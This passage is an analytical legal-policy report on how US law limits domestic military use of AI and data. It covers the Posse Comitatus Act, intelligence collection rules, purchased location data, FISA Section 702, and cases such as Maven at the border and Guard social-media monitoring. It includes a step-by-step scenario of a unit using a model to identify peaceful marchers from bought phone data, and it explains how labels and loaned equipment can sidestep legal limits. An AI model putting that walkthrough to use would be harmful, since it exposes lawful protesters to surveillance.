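But the court refused to suppress the evidence. Judges treat suppression as a last resort, and for breaches of these rules they order it only when it is needed to deter future violations. Christen concluded that the Navy had misunderstood its authority rather than deliberately ignored the law, and should have a chance to correct itself. Government lawyers had told the court that the military was already changing its practices. Christen's conclusion was generous, because Logan had testified that nobody restricted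 his work even after the 2014 ruling. Berzon accepted the result but warned that suppression would be the right remedy if the Navy did something similar again. Three other judges thought that courts could not suppress evidence on this ground unless Congress allowed it.

Two of those three saw no violation. Judge Barry Silverman compared Logan to a Navy patrol that enters a bar to look for misbehaving sailors, sees a civilian commit a crime and calls the police. He added that anyone with the right software could have done what Logan did. The comparison is imperfect because Logan's software could not distinguish sailors from anyone else, so he was investigating everyone.

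*Dreyer* is the most useful precedent for AI because the court found direct participation even though so little about the investigation was physical. Logan never left his office or confronted anyone, and he looked only at files that their owners had made public, which was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. The decision binds only courts in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, though, and the court was enforcing the rules under what is now section 275 rather than the criminal act, which did not then name the Navy.

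### How the tests apply to AI

An Army unit might use a language model to summarise public posts about a planned march and send the summaries to city police. This would not force anyone to do anything. It is probably lawful, because a summary of the likely route and crowd size resembles the aerial photography that courts have allowed, but that is an inference from cases about aircraft. Using a model to search the posts for people to prosecute would be much closer to what Logan did. Ninth Circuit law is settled that the military cannot search a civilian population for offenders on its own initiative without a military reason, even if the material is public.

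A request from the police chief would not clearly solve the problem. The provision on operating equipment refers to requests from federal agencies, and the one on sharing information covers what the military collects during its normal operations. The Office of Legal Counsel has read the information-sharing provision broadly, treating authorised support for law enforcement as a military operation in itself, so soldiers may report whatever they notice while providing it.

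Ranking named people for arrest is harder to defend, and would probably be unlawful if soldiers or the department's civilian employees ran the model, although this too is an inference. Investigating crime is on the *Red Feather* list of active work, and even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that surveillance targeting specific individuals is prohibited. If police simply followed the model's ranking, the military's contribution would also pervade their work.

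The government's best reply would be *Hayes v. Hawes* (1990). In that case, another appeals court found no violation even though Navy agents had shared information, helped with surveillance and made an undercover drug purchase. Civilian police made the search and arrest. But the drugs came from a mall across the street from a naval base, and a sailor had bought some at the mall. A list of protesters would have no such connection to the military.

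This limit is easy to avoid because the military may lend equipment, and courts have held that merely supplying it does not violate the act. If the Army lent the police the same ranking software and they ran it themselves, the act would probably not apply, even if the resulting list were identical.

Filming a whole crowd of marchers by drone raises fewer legal doubts than either of these. The courts in the Wounded Knee cases treated aerial observation as lawful support, and this point is about as settled as any in this area of law. But the department's rules prohibit surveillance of individuals, which would include tracking one marcher.

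In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel approved a plan for military crews to fly surveillance aircraft in an FBI terrorism investigation, with FBI staff choosing the targets. By that reasoning, who chooses the person to track matters more than who flies the aircraft. If the FBI chose the person, the government could cite its own 2002 opinion as precedent. If a military drone's software flagged someone as suspicious and followed them, the choice would be the military's, and the ban on tracking individuals should apply. No ruling discussed here has decided that question.

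### The Los Angeles findings

The first big trial on soldiers' conduct in the recent deployments took place in August 2025, over the troops in Los Angeles. In June, Judge Breyer had found too little evidence that they were breaking the Posse Comitatus Act, but after three days of testimony he found that they had broken it. His *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the traffic blockades and crowd control as part of a systematic use of armed soldiers and military vehicles.

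Most of the soldiers at first received correct instructions, with training slides that listed twelve law enforcement functions the act prohibited. But they also heard, in an order from the top of the Department of Defense, that a "constitutional exception" let them carry out four of these: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. Hegseth later put the exception in a memo, which allowed temporary detention and brief searches wherever federal personnel needed protection. At trial, the government argued that troops could accompany federal personnel even without an actual threat.

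An Army representative coached federal agencies by email on how to word their requests for troops, telling them to replace "security" with "protection", and "surveillance" with "detect, monitor, and report". On a charitable reading, the Army was steering agencies towards tasks the law permits, since section 274 uses the words "detection" and "monitoring" for some border work. But the department never explained which functions "protection" included. An agency could relabel an AI system in the same way without changing what the system does.

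In its defence, the government invoked the president's protective power. *The Posse Comitatus Act Meets the President's "Protective Power"*, by the law professor Vladeck, quotes the government's first brief, in which its lawyers wrote that the troops were "protecting law enforcement". Breyer rejected this defence and ordered the administration to stop violating the act. The court then entered a *Partial Judgment* (2025) for California on those claims.

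The administration appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and *Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2025) sets out its arguments. That appeal is separate from the dispute over who controlled California's Guard. Breyer's findings are the most detailed judicial account of how the act applies in a modern city, but they do not bind other judges because they come from a trial court.

### National defense areas

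On the Mexican border, President Trump instead directed the military in April 2025 to take control of strips of federal land, called national defense areas. Six now exist, in California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas, and each is part of an existing base. Anyone who crosses one without permission is trespassing on a military installation, which is a federal crime. Troops can therefore temporarily detain and search people there, according to WBHM's *Trump expands military use at the southern border. Are there legal limits?*

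Courts have long held that the Posse Comitatus Act does not stop soldiers from keeping order on a base. Using that rule across long stretches of border is new. The law professor Chris Mirasola (2026) reports in *OLC’s Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act* that the military has arrested hundreds of people in these areas.

An August 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests*, concludes that soldiers may also arrest trespassers who have just left a national defense area. The office's first reason is that arresting someone for a crime committed on a base has a military purpose even if the person crosses the boundary first. The second is that a 2015 statute, 10 U.S.C. 2672, lets the defence secretary appoint military personnel to protect the department's property and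 make arrests. The opinion's example is an arsonist who sets fire to military property and runs. The office limits its conclusion to the "immediate vicinity" and gives no view on arrests much later or farther away.

Mirasola objects that the office left out the three tests it had traditionally applied. He also points out that the 2015 statute refers only to civilian staff when it mentions work outside military property. Exceptions to the act must be express, so the statute's silence about soldiers cannot count as permission. He finds little support in the cases on military purpose either, because they involved service members, or investigations that civilian agencies joined, rather than soldiers regularly pursuing civilians off base.

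His argument about the statute is more convincing than his argument about the arsonist, since few judges would expect a guard to let an arsonist go at the fence. But most of these people are crossing land that the office itself says may be empty apart from a few signs. If the government can create a military purpose by transferring land to the Army, it could expand the exception as far as it likes. The office answers that other laws limit how the government can create such areas, and that Congress can add more limits.

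### The plan to deputise the Guard

The plan in the Department of Homeland Security's April 2025 memo on the Guard would have gone much further. American Oversight's *DHS Memo Lays Out Dubious Legal Roadmap for Sidestepping Posse Comitatus Act* (2026) describes the memo, which the watchdog group obtained through a public records request. The president would first federalize Guard members, and the department would then deputize them as immigration officers under 8 U.S.C. 1103(a)(6), which covers delegating immigration powers to federal employees. Federalizing the troops brings them under the Posse Comitatus Act, so the plan works only if the immigration statute counts as an express exception to the Act.

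Critics reply that Congress never intended the provision to be used that way. The government's own lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel reached a similar conclusion in 1994, when they found that a power to delegate immigration enforcement to "any employee of the United States" did not clearly extend to soldiers doing work that would otherwise break the act. The office relied on that opinion again in 2021. NOTUS's *DHS Memo Sought to Deputize National Guard for Immigration Arrests* reports that no Guard members had arrested unauthorised immigrants, though some had done background immigration work and protected federal agents during arrests.

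A less visible option is to lend military personnel to civilian agencies. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Detailing Attorneys to the Department of Justice to Serve as Immigration Judges* (2025) approved using military lawyers as immigration judges if they work full-time under civilian control. The same argument might cover a military data analyst on loan to the FBI, although the opinion concerns lawyers and no court has extended it that far.

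### Why prosecutions are almost unknown

The Office of Legal Counsel knows of only two prosecutions under the act. Both were of Army officers in 1879, and both probably ended in acquittal. The act's wording partly explains why prosecutions are so rare. It punishes whoever "willfully uses" the troops, not the soldiers who follow the order, so the likely defendants are commanders and senior officials. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. That is difficult when courts use three different tests, and harder still if the Justice Department, which would have to bring the case, has advised in writing that the conduct is legal.

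Other remedies are weak too. Suppression of evidence is rare, though the 2014 *Dreyer* ruling cites state courts in Hawaii and Oklahoma that have ordered it. Suppression also helps only people who face criminal charges. A protester who was tracked by a military system but never prosecuted has no trial from which to exclude the evidence, and may never learn of the tracking. An injunction like Breyer's can stop a continuing practice, but someone has to discover the practice and sue.

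The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* concludes that compliance ordinarily comes from military self-restraint. The Los Angeles deployment shows that this restraint can be fragile. At a briefing on the first day, everyone present agreed that federalized troops could not enforce the law. The instruction about a constitutional exception came later, from superiors. No soldiers are known to have reported violations, and they had been told that the four functions were lawful.

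The Brennan Center wants Congress to let injured people sue for damages, exclude evidence obtained through any violation, and prohibit indirect support as well as direct participation. The ban on indirect support would do the most to bring software within the act, because it would cover an Army model that police only consult, and probably one that they borrow. It would also end much of the lending, training and information-sharing that Congress allowed in 1981, unless lawmakers wrote new exceptions.

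## What may the US military do with data about people at home?

The Posse Comitatus Act does little to stop the military from keeping files on people. Separate rules cover such files, and many were written in the 1970s and early 1980s, after the public learned that the Army had been watching protesters.

### The Army's data bank

After President Johnson sent troops to Detroit during the 1967 riots, the Army concluded that it knew too little about the cities it might have to enter. It began gathering information on public events that could lead to disorder. According to the Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), reports went to Fort Holabird in Maryland, where Army Intelligence stored them in a computer and passed them on to major Army posts around the country. Most of the information came from newspapers and other publications. Agents also went to public meetings and noted the sponsor,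 speakers and crowd size. Civilian police supplied some information too.

The government told the courts that Army Intelligence had about 1,000 agents, who spent 94 percent of their time on unrelated work, mainly security clearances. Just Security puts the number of agents at 1,500. If the government's figures are right, the Army needed only the equivalent of about 60 full-time agents to watch protest movements across the country.

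Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the system in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. *Laird v. Tatum and Article III Standing* (2016) quotes his statement that the Army had been "closely watching civilian political activity". A Senate subcommittee under Sam Ervin held hearings. Meanwhile, the Army reviewed the system and destroyed the computer records and a file that critics called the blacklist, keeping one copy because of a pending lawsuit. It promised to report in future only on violence, or a high risk of it, that police and the National Guard could not control. It also promised to keep those reports off computers and destroy them after 60 days.

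### Who can sue

A group of activists had brought the lawsuit, *Laird v. Tatum*, against the Army. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the activists had no case a federal court could hear, so it never decided whether the surveillance was legal. Lawyers now discuss the Court's reason as a question of standing. To sue in federal court, people must show that they have suffered a concrete injury or are about to, that the defendant caused it, and that a court can remedy it.

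The activists admitted that the Army had taken no specific action against them. They argued that the mere existence of the data bank frightened people out of speaking and protesting, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that in earlier cases the chilling effect had come from a rule that applied to the person suing. Arizona, for example, had refused to let a woman practise law because she would not answer questions about the organisations she belonged to. Burger concluded that people could not sue just because they knew about the data bank and feared what the Army might later do with it.

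The activists' lawyer had told the trial judge that the Army might arrive at a future disorder with its "list of troublemakers" and put people in military prisons. The judge answered that the courts could still release anyone held unlawfully. That gives some protection to people soldiers have already detained, but none to those who stay away from a march to avoid getting on the list.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made such cases even harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The plaintiffs regularly spoke to people who were likely targets, and some had flown abroad to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled against them, again by five votes to four. It held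 that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target and what it would manage to intercept. The plaintiffs could not rely on their travel costs either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

These two decisions require people to prove that the government is watching them, even though the government keeps its surveillance secret. In *Clapper*, the government assured the Court that criminal defendants would learn of the surveillance if prosecutors used it against them. Prosecutors had not been telling defendants, and the Justice Department changed its practice that autumn after this came to light. No comparable law requires the military to tell people that it has bought their data.

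### The present rules

Which rules apply depends mostly on whether the unit holding the data does intelligence work.

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12333, the basic charter for intelligence agencies, in 1981. It allows them to collect information about US persons (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American organisations) only in listed categories, which include foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and publicly available information. Agencies may not collect foreign intelligence to find out about the domestic activities of US persons. As the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016) explains, the order also requires each agency to have detailed procedures that the attorney general has approved.

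Manual 5240.01, which the department rewrote in 2016, contains those procedures for its intelligence units, such as the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. A unit may generally keep information about US persons for up to five years while it decides whether it needs the information permanently. It may not collect information solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, but this ban does not cover collection that has a second purpose, such as investigating a suspected foreign connection.

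The rest of the Department of Defense, from an infantry division to an office that guards bases, follows the stricter *DoD Directive 5200.27* (1980). Units may not collect, process or store information on people outside the department unless an approved mission makes it essential. During civil unrest, they need advance permission from the secretary or under secretary of the Army, who may give it only when there is "a distinct threat" of disorder beyond what state and local authorities can handle. No one may gather information on people solely because they lawfully oppose government policy. Computerised data banks on civilians need approval from a senior Pentagon official, and units must normally destroy what they gather within 90 days. They may still report crimes and threats to the police. The tightest limits therefore fall on the units with the least capacity for surveillance, which is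 a little perverse.

The main published policy on domestic military drone use is a memorandum that Defense Secretary James Mattis signed in 2018. It allows drone flights for training. It also allows flights to help civilian authorities, for example after a wildfire, usually with the secretary's approval. Armed drones may fly only for training, exercises and testing. Crews may not surveil specifically identified US persons unless the secretary expressly approves it and the law allows it.

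| Rule | Who must follow it | Who can change it | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence agencies | The president | No, the order expressly creates no rights |
| Manual 5240.01 | Defense intelligence units | The defence secretary and the attorney general | No, it is internal guidance |
| Directive 5200.27 | The rest of the department | The defence secretary | Probably not, as it gives civilians no right to sue |
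| Domestic drone policy | Units flying the department's drones | The defence secretary | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | Federal agencies | Congress | Yes, in some cases |

The president may not even have to change the executive order openly. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that the Office of Legal Counsel considered a president free to depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. *Dreyer*, the case about the Navy's search of civilian computers, also offers little help, because the judges were enforcing rules that Congress had ordered the department to write. None of the first four rules in the table was written on Congress's orders.

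The Privacy Act is a statute that forbids agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. An agency may keep such a record only if a statute or the person it describes expressly permits it, or if the record is part of an authorised law enforcement activity. People can sue for damages if an agency breaks the act intentionally or wilfully.

### What counts as "collection"

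Most of these protections begin when a unit "collects" information, so their reach depends on how the rules define that word. Under the rules in force before 2016, electronically intercepted information did not count as collected until someone processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore store huge amounts of data without officially collecting any of it. The Intercept (2014) published a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook that told analysts to "adjust your vocabulary" before reading the rules.

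The 2016 manual for the department's intelligence units treats information as collected as soon as a unit receives it. An article carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command presents this change as a way to apply the protections consistently. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous contributors on Astral Codex Ten, complains that the government still reserves the word "collecting" for searching its databases, but this is out of date for these units. The manual does not count information that an analyst views on an outside website or database without copying or using it, or information that another intelligence agency passes on.

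The rules become looser once a unit holds the data. An analyst who wants to search it for an American generally needs a reason connected to the unit's mission, must try to avoid irrelevant results, and must record why the search was necessary. An annex from the Department of Defense (2021) adds rules for intercepted communications. These searches usually don't require a judge's approval. The government reasons that the intrusion took place when it obtained the data, and that looking again at something it lawfully holds is not a second intrusion. That argument was easier to accept when looking took so long that an analyst with a million records could study only a few people.

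A language model removes much of that practical limit. As Just Security points out, an analyst can ask a model who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to join a protest, and studies have found that models can infer people's politics from text that never mentions the subject. The unit receives no new data, and the analyst doesn't type anyone's name, but rules on searching for Americans largely assume that a search starts with a name, phone number or other identifier. Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, raises this problem for surveillance databases, where staff could prompt a model instead of running a conventional query. To close this gap, a department could treat any prompt likely to return information on Americans as a search for Americans.

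### Buying data instead of demanding it

Phone apps, websites and data brokers sell records of people's locations, browsing histories and purchases, and the military buys some of this commercially available information. Several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, according to Just Security. Manual 5240.01 classifies information that the public can buy as publicly available, which makes it one of the easier kinds to collect.

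The constitutional argument starts with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone from his phone companies without a warrant. Under earlier cases, people had no Fourth Amendment protection for records they had shared with a business. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that such location records were too revealing for that rule to apply, and that police generally needed a warrant to get them.

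Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow. He left open how it applied to tracking a phone in real time and to demanding a list of every phone near a cell tower, and he did not address collection methods involving foreign affairs or national security. The Court had no reason to discuss data purchases, because the police had used a court order to get the records.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), another robbery case. Police had obtained phone locations from Google for a much shorter period, a matter of hours. The Court held that this was also a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location. But the government had again demanded the data from a company, and Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the ruling as narrow and incremental.

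Government agencies maintain that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant for data they buy. No court had decided the question when the article *End-Running Warrants* appeared. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, agrees with the agencies in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021). The usual argument is that the amendment restrains the government, and that the government has not forced a company to do anything if the company sells its records willingly. Police may generally buy what any other customer can buy.

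In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) rejects the assumption that the Fourth Amendment can never apply when the government buys data. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited in Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, compares such purchases to paying a landlord for a spare key to search a tenant's home. The comparison works only if people keep a right in their location records after an app has them, as tenants do in their homes. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* suggest that they do, which makes the government's position weaker than it was in 2021. But an app user may have agreed to the sale in the terms of service, and a broker can offer the same records to advertisers. Agencies will probably keep buying the records until a court rules on the practice.

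Agencies have some internal limits. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it kept American phone locations in a separate database and had allowed staff to search them only five times in two and a half years. This restraint came from the agency's own policy. A 2024 framework for all intelligence agencies calls for extra protection for "sensitive" purchased data, but Just Security notes that it does not list location data as sensitive. Each agency also decides for itself whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information.

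### What Congress has and has not done

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar proposals, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, were still pending in July 2026 and will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. After *Chatrie*, Don Bell of The Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to ban warrantless purchases.

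Much of the argument in Congress has been about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The program can target only foreigners abroad, an estimated 349,823 in 2025, but it also picks up their conversations with Americans. The National Security Agency collects much of the data, which the FBI can then search for information about Americans without a warrant. The FBI did so 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

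Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they run out. The special court that supervises the program approved the latest orders on 17 March 2026, so the Brennan Center expects them to last until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Such an order would replace a court-supervised program with one based on the president's claimed powers.

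Three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the Central Intelligence Agency, asked Congress in November to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but this was still undecided on 18 November. More than 25 civil society groups opposed that plan. They want a court order before anyone searches for Americans, and an end to the purchase of personal data. These reforms are separate, because a warrant rule for Section 702 would still let an analyst search phone locations that the same agency had bought.

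### A march, step by step

Suppose several thousand people march peacefully past a federal building. Afterwards, a military unit buys the location records of phones that were nearby. It uses a model to find out who the owners are, where they work and which earlier marches they attended.

An ordinary Army unit needs advance permission under Directive 5200.27 to buy the records, and the Army secretary should refuse it, because a peaceful march that has already ended poses no threat beyond the capacity of the police. An intelligence unit has more freedom to buy them. Manual 5240.01 treats the records as publicly available, though the unit still needs an intelligence purpose, and buying so much data on Americans may require a senior official's approval. Interest in the marchers' opinions would not be a valid purpose, but a suspicion that a foreign group had helped organise the march might be.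 The courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment also requires a warrant.

The broker's records identify phones by number, not name. To attach names, the model can find where each phone is overnight and match the address to a list of residents. If the unit buys that list for this purpose, that counts as a new collection, and the unit needs a reason for it. If it already holds the list, only the looser rules on searching apply. A unit doing this for the police would also be subject to the ban on soldiers surveilling individuals.

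A person's employer is easy to find on public profiles, which an intelligence unit may generally consult if it has a valid purpose. The model might also guess the employer from a phone's location during working hours. The manual's definition of collection depends on receiving information, and nobody has sent the unit the employer's name, so it is unclear whether the guess counts as collected. The limits on keeping and sharing information about Americans should still apply to it.

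Finding out who attended past marches requires old location data. An ordinary unit should have destroyed its records after 90 days, but an intelligence unit may have years of them and can search them for a documented reason. This step raises the clearest problem under the Privacy Act because it produces a list of the protests each person attended. The government could invoke the law enforcement exception, but that defence is weaker for the Army than for the FBI because the Army normally has no authority to enforce the law against civilians.

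Even so, the marchers would struggle to get a remedy. They would first have to learn that the list existed, and then prove a financial loss, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that damages under the Privacy Act do not cover emotional distress. The claim would be much stronger if the unit passed the list to immigration officers or an employer and someone lost a job as a result.

### Is mass surveillance already illegal?

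During a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that AI companies need not add their own ban on mass surveillance of Americans because the law and the department's policies already bar it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department has enough policy on AI to avoid a regulatory vacuum. The law professor Michael Dorf argues in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but he still thinks Anthropic had good reason to want the ban in writing.

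Critics reply that the answer depends on what the government calls surveillance. Just Security observes that officials don't count data they buy as surveillance, and Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* adds that they don't count foreign intelligence programs either, because these do not target Americans. Astral Codex Ten goes further, claiming that agencies can do whatever they want with most purchased data, even give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. For the military, that is an exaggeration, because it overlooks the directive's restrictions on data banks, the manual's requirement of a valid purpose, and the Privacy Act.

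The critics have a stronger case about data purchased in bulk. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "the collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", according to a *New York Times* report quoted by EPIC, a privacy group. Officials who thought the law already prohibited this would have had little reason to ask for it. Officials can also interpret the foreign intelligence rules broadly. The administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe as terrorists, and Just Security warns that such designations could be used to investigate American groups with even remote ties to those affiliates. An intelligence unit could then describe its interest in a march as foreign intelligence, even if every marcher was American.

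## Where has military AI already been used inside a country's borders?

Most of the public evidence on the domestic use of military AI comes from the United States, much of it from the armed forces' own publicity. The earliest American uses were for finding fires.

### Fires and hurricanes

In 2019 the Pentagon's AI centre, the JAIC, described a system that analysed video from an aircraft and marked the areas that were burning. The National Guard began a pilot program called FireGuard the same year. FireGuard uses an algorithm to analyse data from military satellites and alerts firefighters, according to the National Guard Bureau's *FireGuard Program Enhances National Guard Wildfire-fighting* (2022).

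A newer system, Project Theia, gathers video from drones, helicopters and civilian aircraft in one place and uses AI to overlay roads, landmarks and other data on the live video. Smith's *Guard Employs AI to Battle Wildfires, Improve Disaster Response* (2024) explains that analysts used to draw such maps by hand. Theia had passed its tests by early 2025. An officer quoted in National Guard Magazine's *AI & Domestic Response* (2025) recommends it for search and rescue as well.

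Neither account gives the legal authority for the fire missions, but helping firefighters raises no Posse Comitatus problem because it isn't law enforcement. The programs also monitor land rather than people, so they fall outside the narrow definition of domestic military AI. But the equipment could have other uses. The hard part of building Theia was getting video from many kinds of aircraft into one format so that a Guard data officer could "run AI algorithms on it". The same format would work for video of a crowd, though none of these accounts describes a flight over a protest.

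After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, about 1,000 active-duty Army soldiers went to North Carolina, where they used an AI program called Maven Smart System to work out where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water each area needed. The affected states had asked for help under the Pentagon's ordinary arrangements for supporting civil authorities, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*. The National Guard had already used its own algorithms in responding to fires, although National Guard Magazine calls the Helene response the debut of AI in disaster response.

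Maven is a decision support system that combines data from many sources, analyses them with machine learning and displays the results to commanders. The Department of Defense started the project in 2017, and the company Palantir supplies the software. Its main purpose is war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

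### The southern border

Northern Command, the headquarters for US military operations in and around the homeland, also uses Maven. In Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing* (2025), the Army's chief data officer, David Markowitz, said that Northern Command's version includes "things the Army could never legally have access to", such as law enforcement data and information from Homeland Security. He said the command could hold this data because of its own authorities and relationships, but he did not name a law or say how many of the records concern Americans.

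The Army's own Palantir platform holds data on its troops and equipment and sends some of it to Northern Command's Maven. Users can move between the two with one identity, which the network checks to decide what each person may see. A legal barrier between the Army and police records therefore seems to depend partly on account permissions.

Since May 2026, Army data scientists have been building forecasting models inside Maven for the military task force on the border. Mills (2026), in *Advancing the frontline*, writes that commanders had been working from week-old data. The new models would use live detections and outside factors that affect border traffic to predict where to send mobile radar and quick reaction forces. Mills, who works for the Army unit involved, says the mission is a priority because of an executive order on "invasion". The troops serve under Title 10, so the Posse Comitatus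 Act applies to them.

The models are unfinished, and Mills gives no error rates. She says the team wants an accuracy of "three to five standard deviations", but a standard deviation measures how spread out data are, so readers cannot tell from this target how often a forecast would be right.

Forecasting how many people will cross a stretch of desert doesn't involve following any one of them, so it would probably be lawful under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of the ban on military surveillance. Some of the sensors are harder to defend under that reading. The U.S. Army's *CPE-IEW&S Systems Bolster Southern Border Security* advertises one camera system as helping commanders "identify and track individuals". The Army may only mean following an unknown figure across open ground, which is less intrusive than tracking a named person. Troops also watch the border with long-range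 cameras and scopes (Atlas, 2025, *DOD systems bolster border security operations*), which don't need AI to work.

Small autonomous boats on the Rio Grande, in one of the national defense areas, carry sensors for up to six months without refuelling and send what they detect to systems that several agencies share. *Joint Task Force–Southern Border deploys cutting edge tech transforming border operations* (Hewitt, 2026), a military press story, quotes leaders who call the border "the DoW's newest laboratory". It doesn't say whether software on the boats recognises people or whether a human watches the feed.

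### Lasers against drones

Late on 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, for a planned ten days but reopened it within hours. An unnamed official told NPR that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, fire a laser at what the agency believed was a Mexican cartel's drone (Michigan Public, 2026). The weapon was reportedly LOCUST, a 20-kilowatt laser that belongs to the Army (Trevithick, 2026).

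Accounts differ on what the laser hit. CBS News's sources said the target was a party balloon, while OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it hit nothing. Two weeks later, the military itself shot down a drone near Fort Hancock that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection. The military must notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in US airspace. Senator Tammy Duckworth called for an independent investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon and the FAA were testing the technology together.

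It is unclear whether the use of the LOCUST laser counts as military AI. Trevithick describes cameras that find and follow a target, and radar that points them toward it, but does not say whether software or a person chooses what to shoot. None of these accounts shows that LOCUST is an autonomous weapon. The Army owned the laser, but a civilian operated it the first time it was fired, so that firing was not a military use as the term is defined in debates over soldiers and police.

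### The 2020 protest flights

The most thorough official investigation of recent military surveillance at American protests concerned aircraft that were not reported to use AI. Between 1 and 4 June 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's death in police custody, the Air National Guard flew seven missions with RC-26B reconnaissance planes over Minneapolis, Phoenix, Washington and El Dorado County in California. The planes gave police and Guard units a view of crowds and fires.

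The Air Force Inspector General's *RC-26B Operations 1* (2020) concluded that the flights collected no personal information. The cameras took ordinary and infrared pictures that showed buildings, roads and the basic features of vehicles, but not a person's race or gender. Investigators found no sign that crews had tracked individuals, although a crew that saw something suspicious could have followed the person and directed police to the spot. The Arizona and California flights each carried two local police officers.

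The Guard had still broken the rules on approval. The RC-26B counted as intelligence equipment, so the defence secretary had to authorise its use, and he had not. There was no evidence that he knew about the Washington flights until the media reported them. The National Guard Bureau had wrongly decided that the plane was not intelligence equipment, and some crew members flew on orders for border or counterdrug work. The Air Force Inspector General blamed vague Pentagon policies for many of these mistakes.

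The flight over Phoenix raised a more serious concern. Police there used the plane to decide where to send people to break up gatherings that may have been peaceful and legal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force IG*. The inspector general wrote that there is "no scenario" in which the military's equipment may be used to deter lawful protests. The flights did not violate the rules against collecting intelligence on Americans, as an Associated Press story on PBS reported, but that finding depended heavily on the poor detail of the pictures, and sharper cameras with face recognition would have made it a different case.

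The inspector general rejected the idea that an intelligence plane is exempt from oversight because the Guard is flying it or because the money came from a different budget. He took the same view of a Guard team that processed images from Washington on ordinary commercial computers. His reasoning could also apply to software, in which case a unit could not avoid the rules simply by buying its analysis software off the shelf.

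### Washington since 2025

The clearest American case of military AI in a city is the current National Guard deployment in Washington. Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee visited the D.C. Guard three times between September 2025 and January 2026, after the Department of Defense failed to answer their questions. They report in *At What Cost?* that the Guard uses Maven and three commercial services, Dataminr First Alert, Meltwater and Cision, to support its mission. Dataminr says it uses AI to scan social media and alert customers to "high-impact events", according to StateScoop.

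The staff say the purpose is to monitor "narratives" on social media. This monitoring could affect anyone who posts publicly about the deployment, whether or not they live in Washington. The legal basis the staff give is for the deployment as a whole. They cite two executive orders on a crime emergency and say the out-of-state troops are in Title 32 status. The US Marshals Service has deputised the troops, but the D.C. Guard told the staff that its members do no law enforcement and that the deputisation lets them carry their weapons.

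The staff found no clear indication that the Guard was violating anyone's constitutional rights. That finding deserves some weight because the staff work for senators who oppose the deployment, but it is based on visits and the Guard's own answers. The staff argue that this kind of monitoring needs First Amendment safeguards and training that police are more likely to have.

Much depends on how the Guard uses the tools. An alert about a fire or a blocked road is hardly surveillance. If the Pentagon's 1980 directive against gathering information on people solely because they oppose government policy covers Guard members in this status, tracking what particular critics say about the troops would be hard to reconcile with it. The inspector general's 2020 reasoning also suggests that using Maven might require the defence secretary's approval, though that reasoning was about planes.

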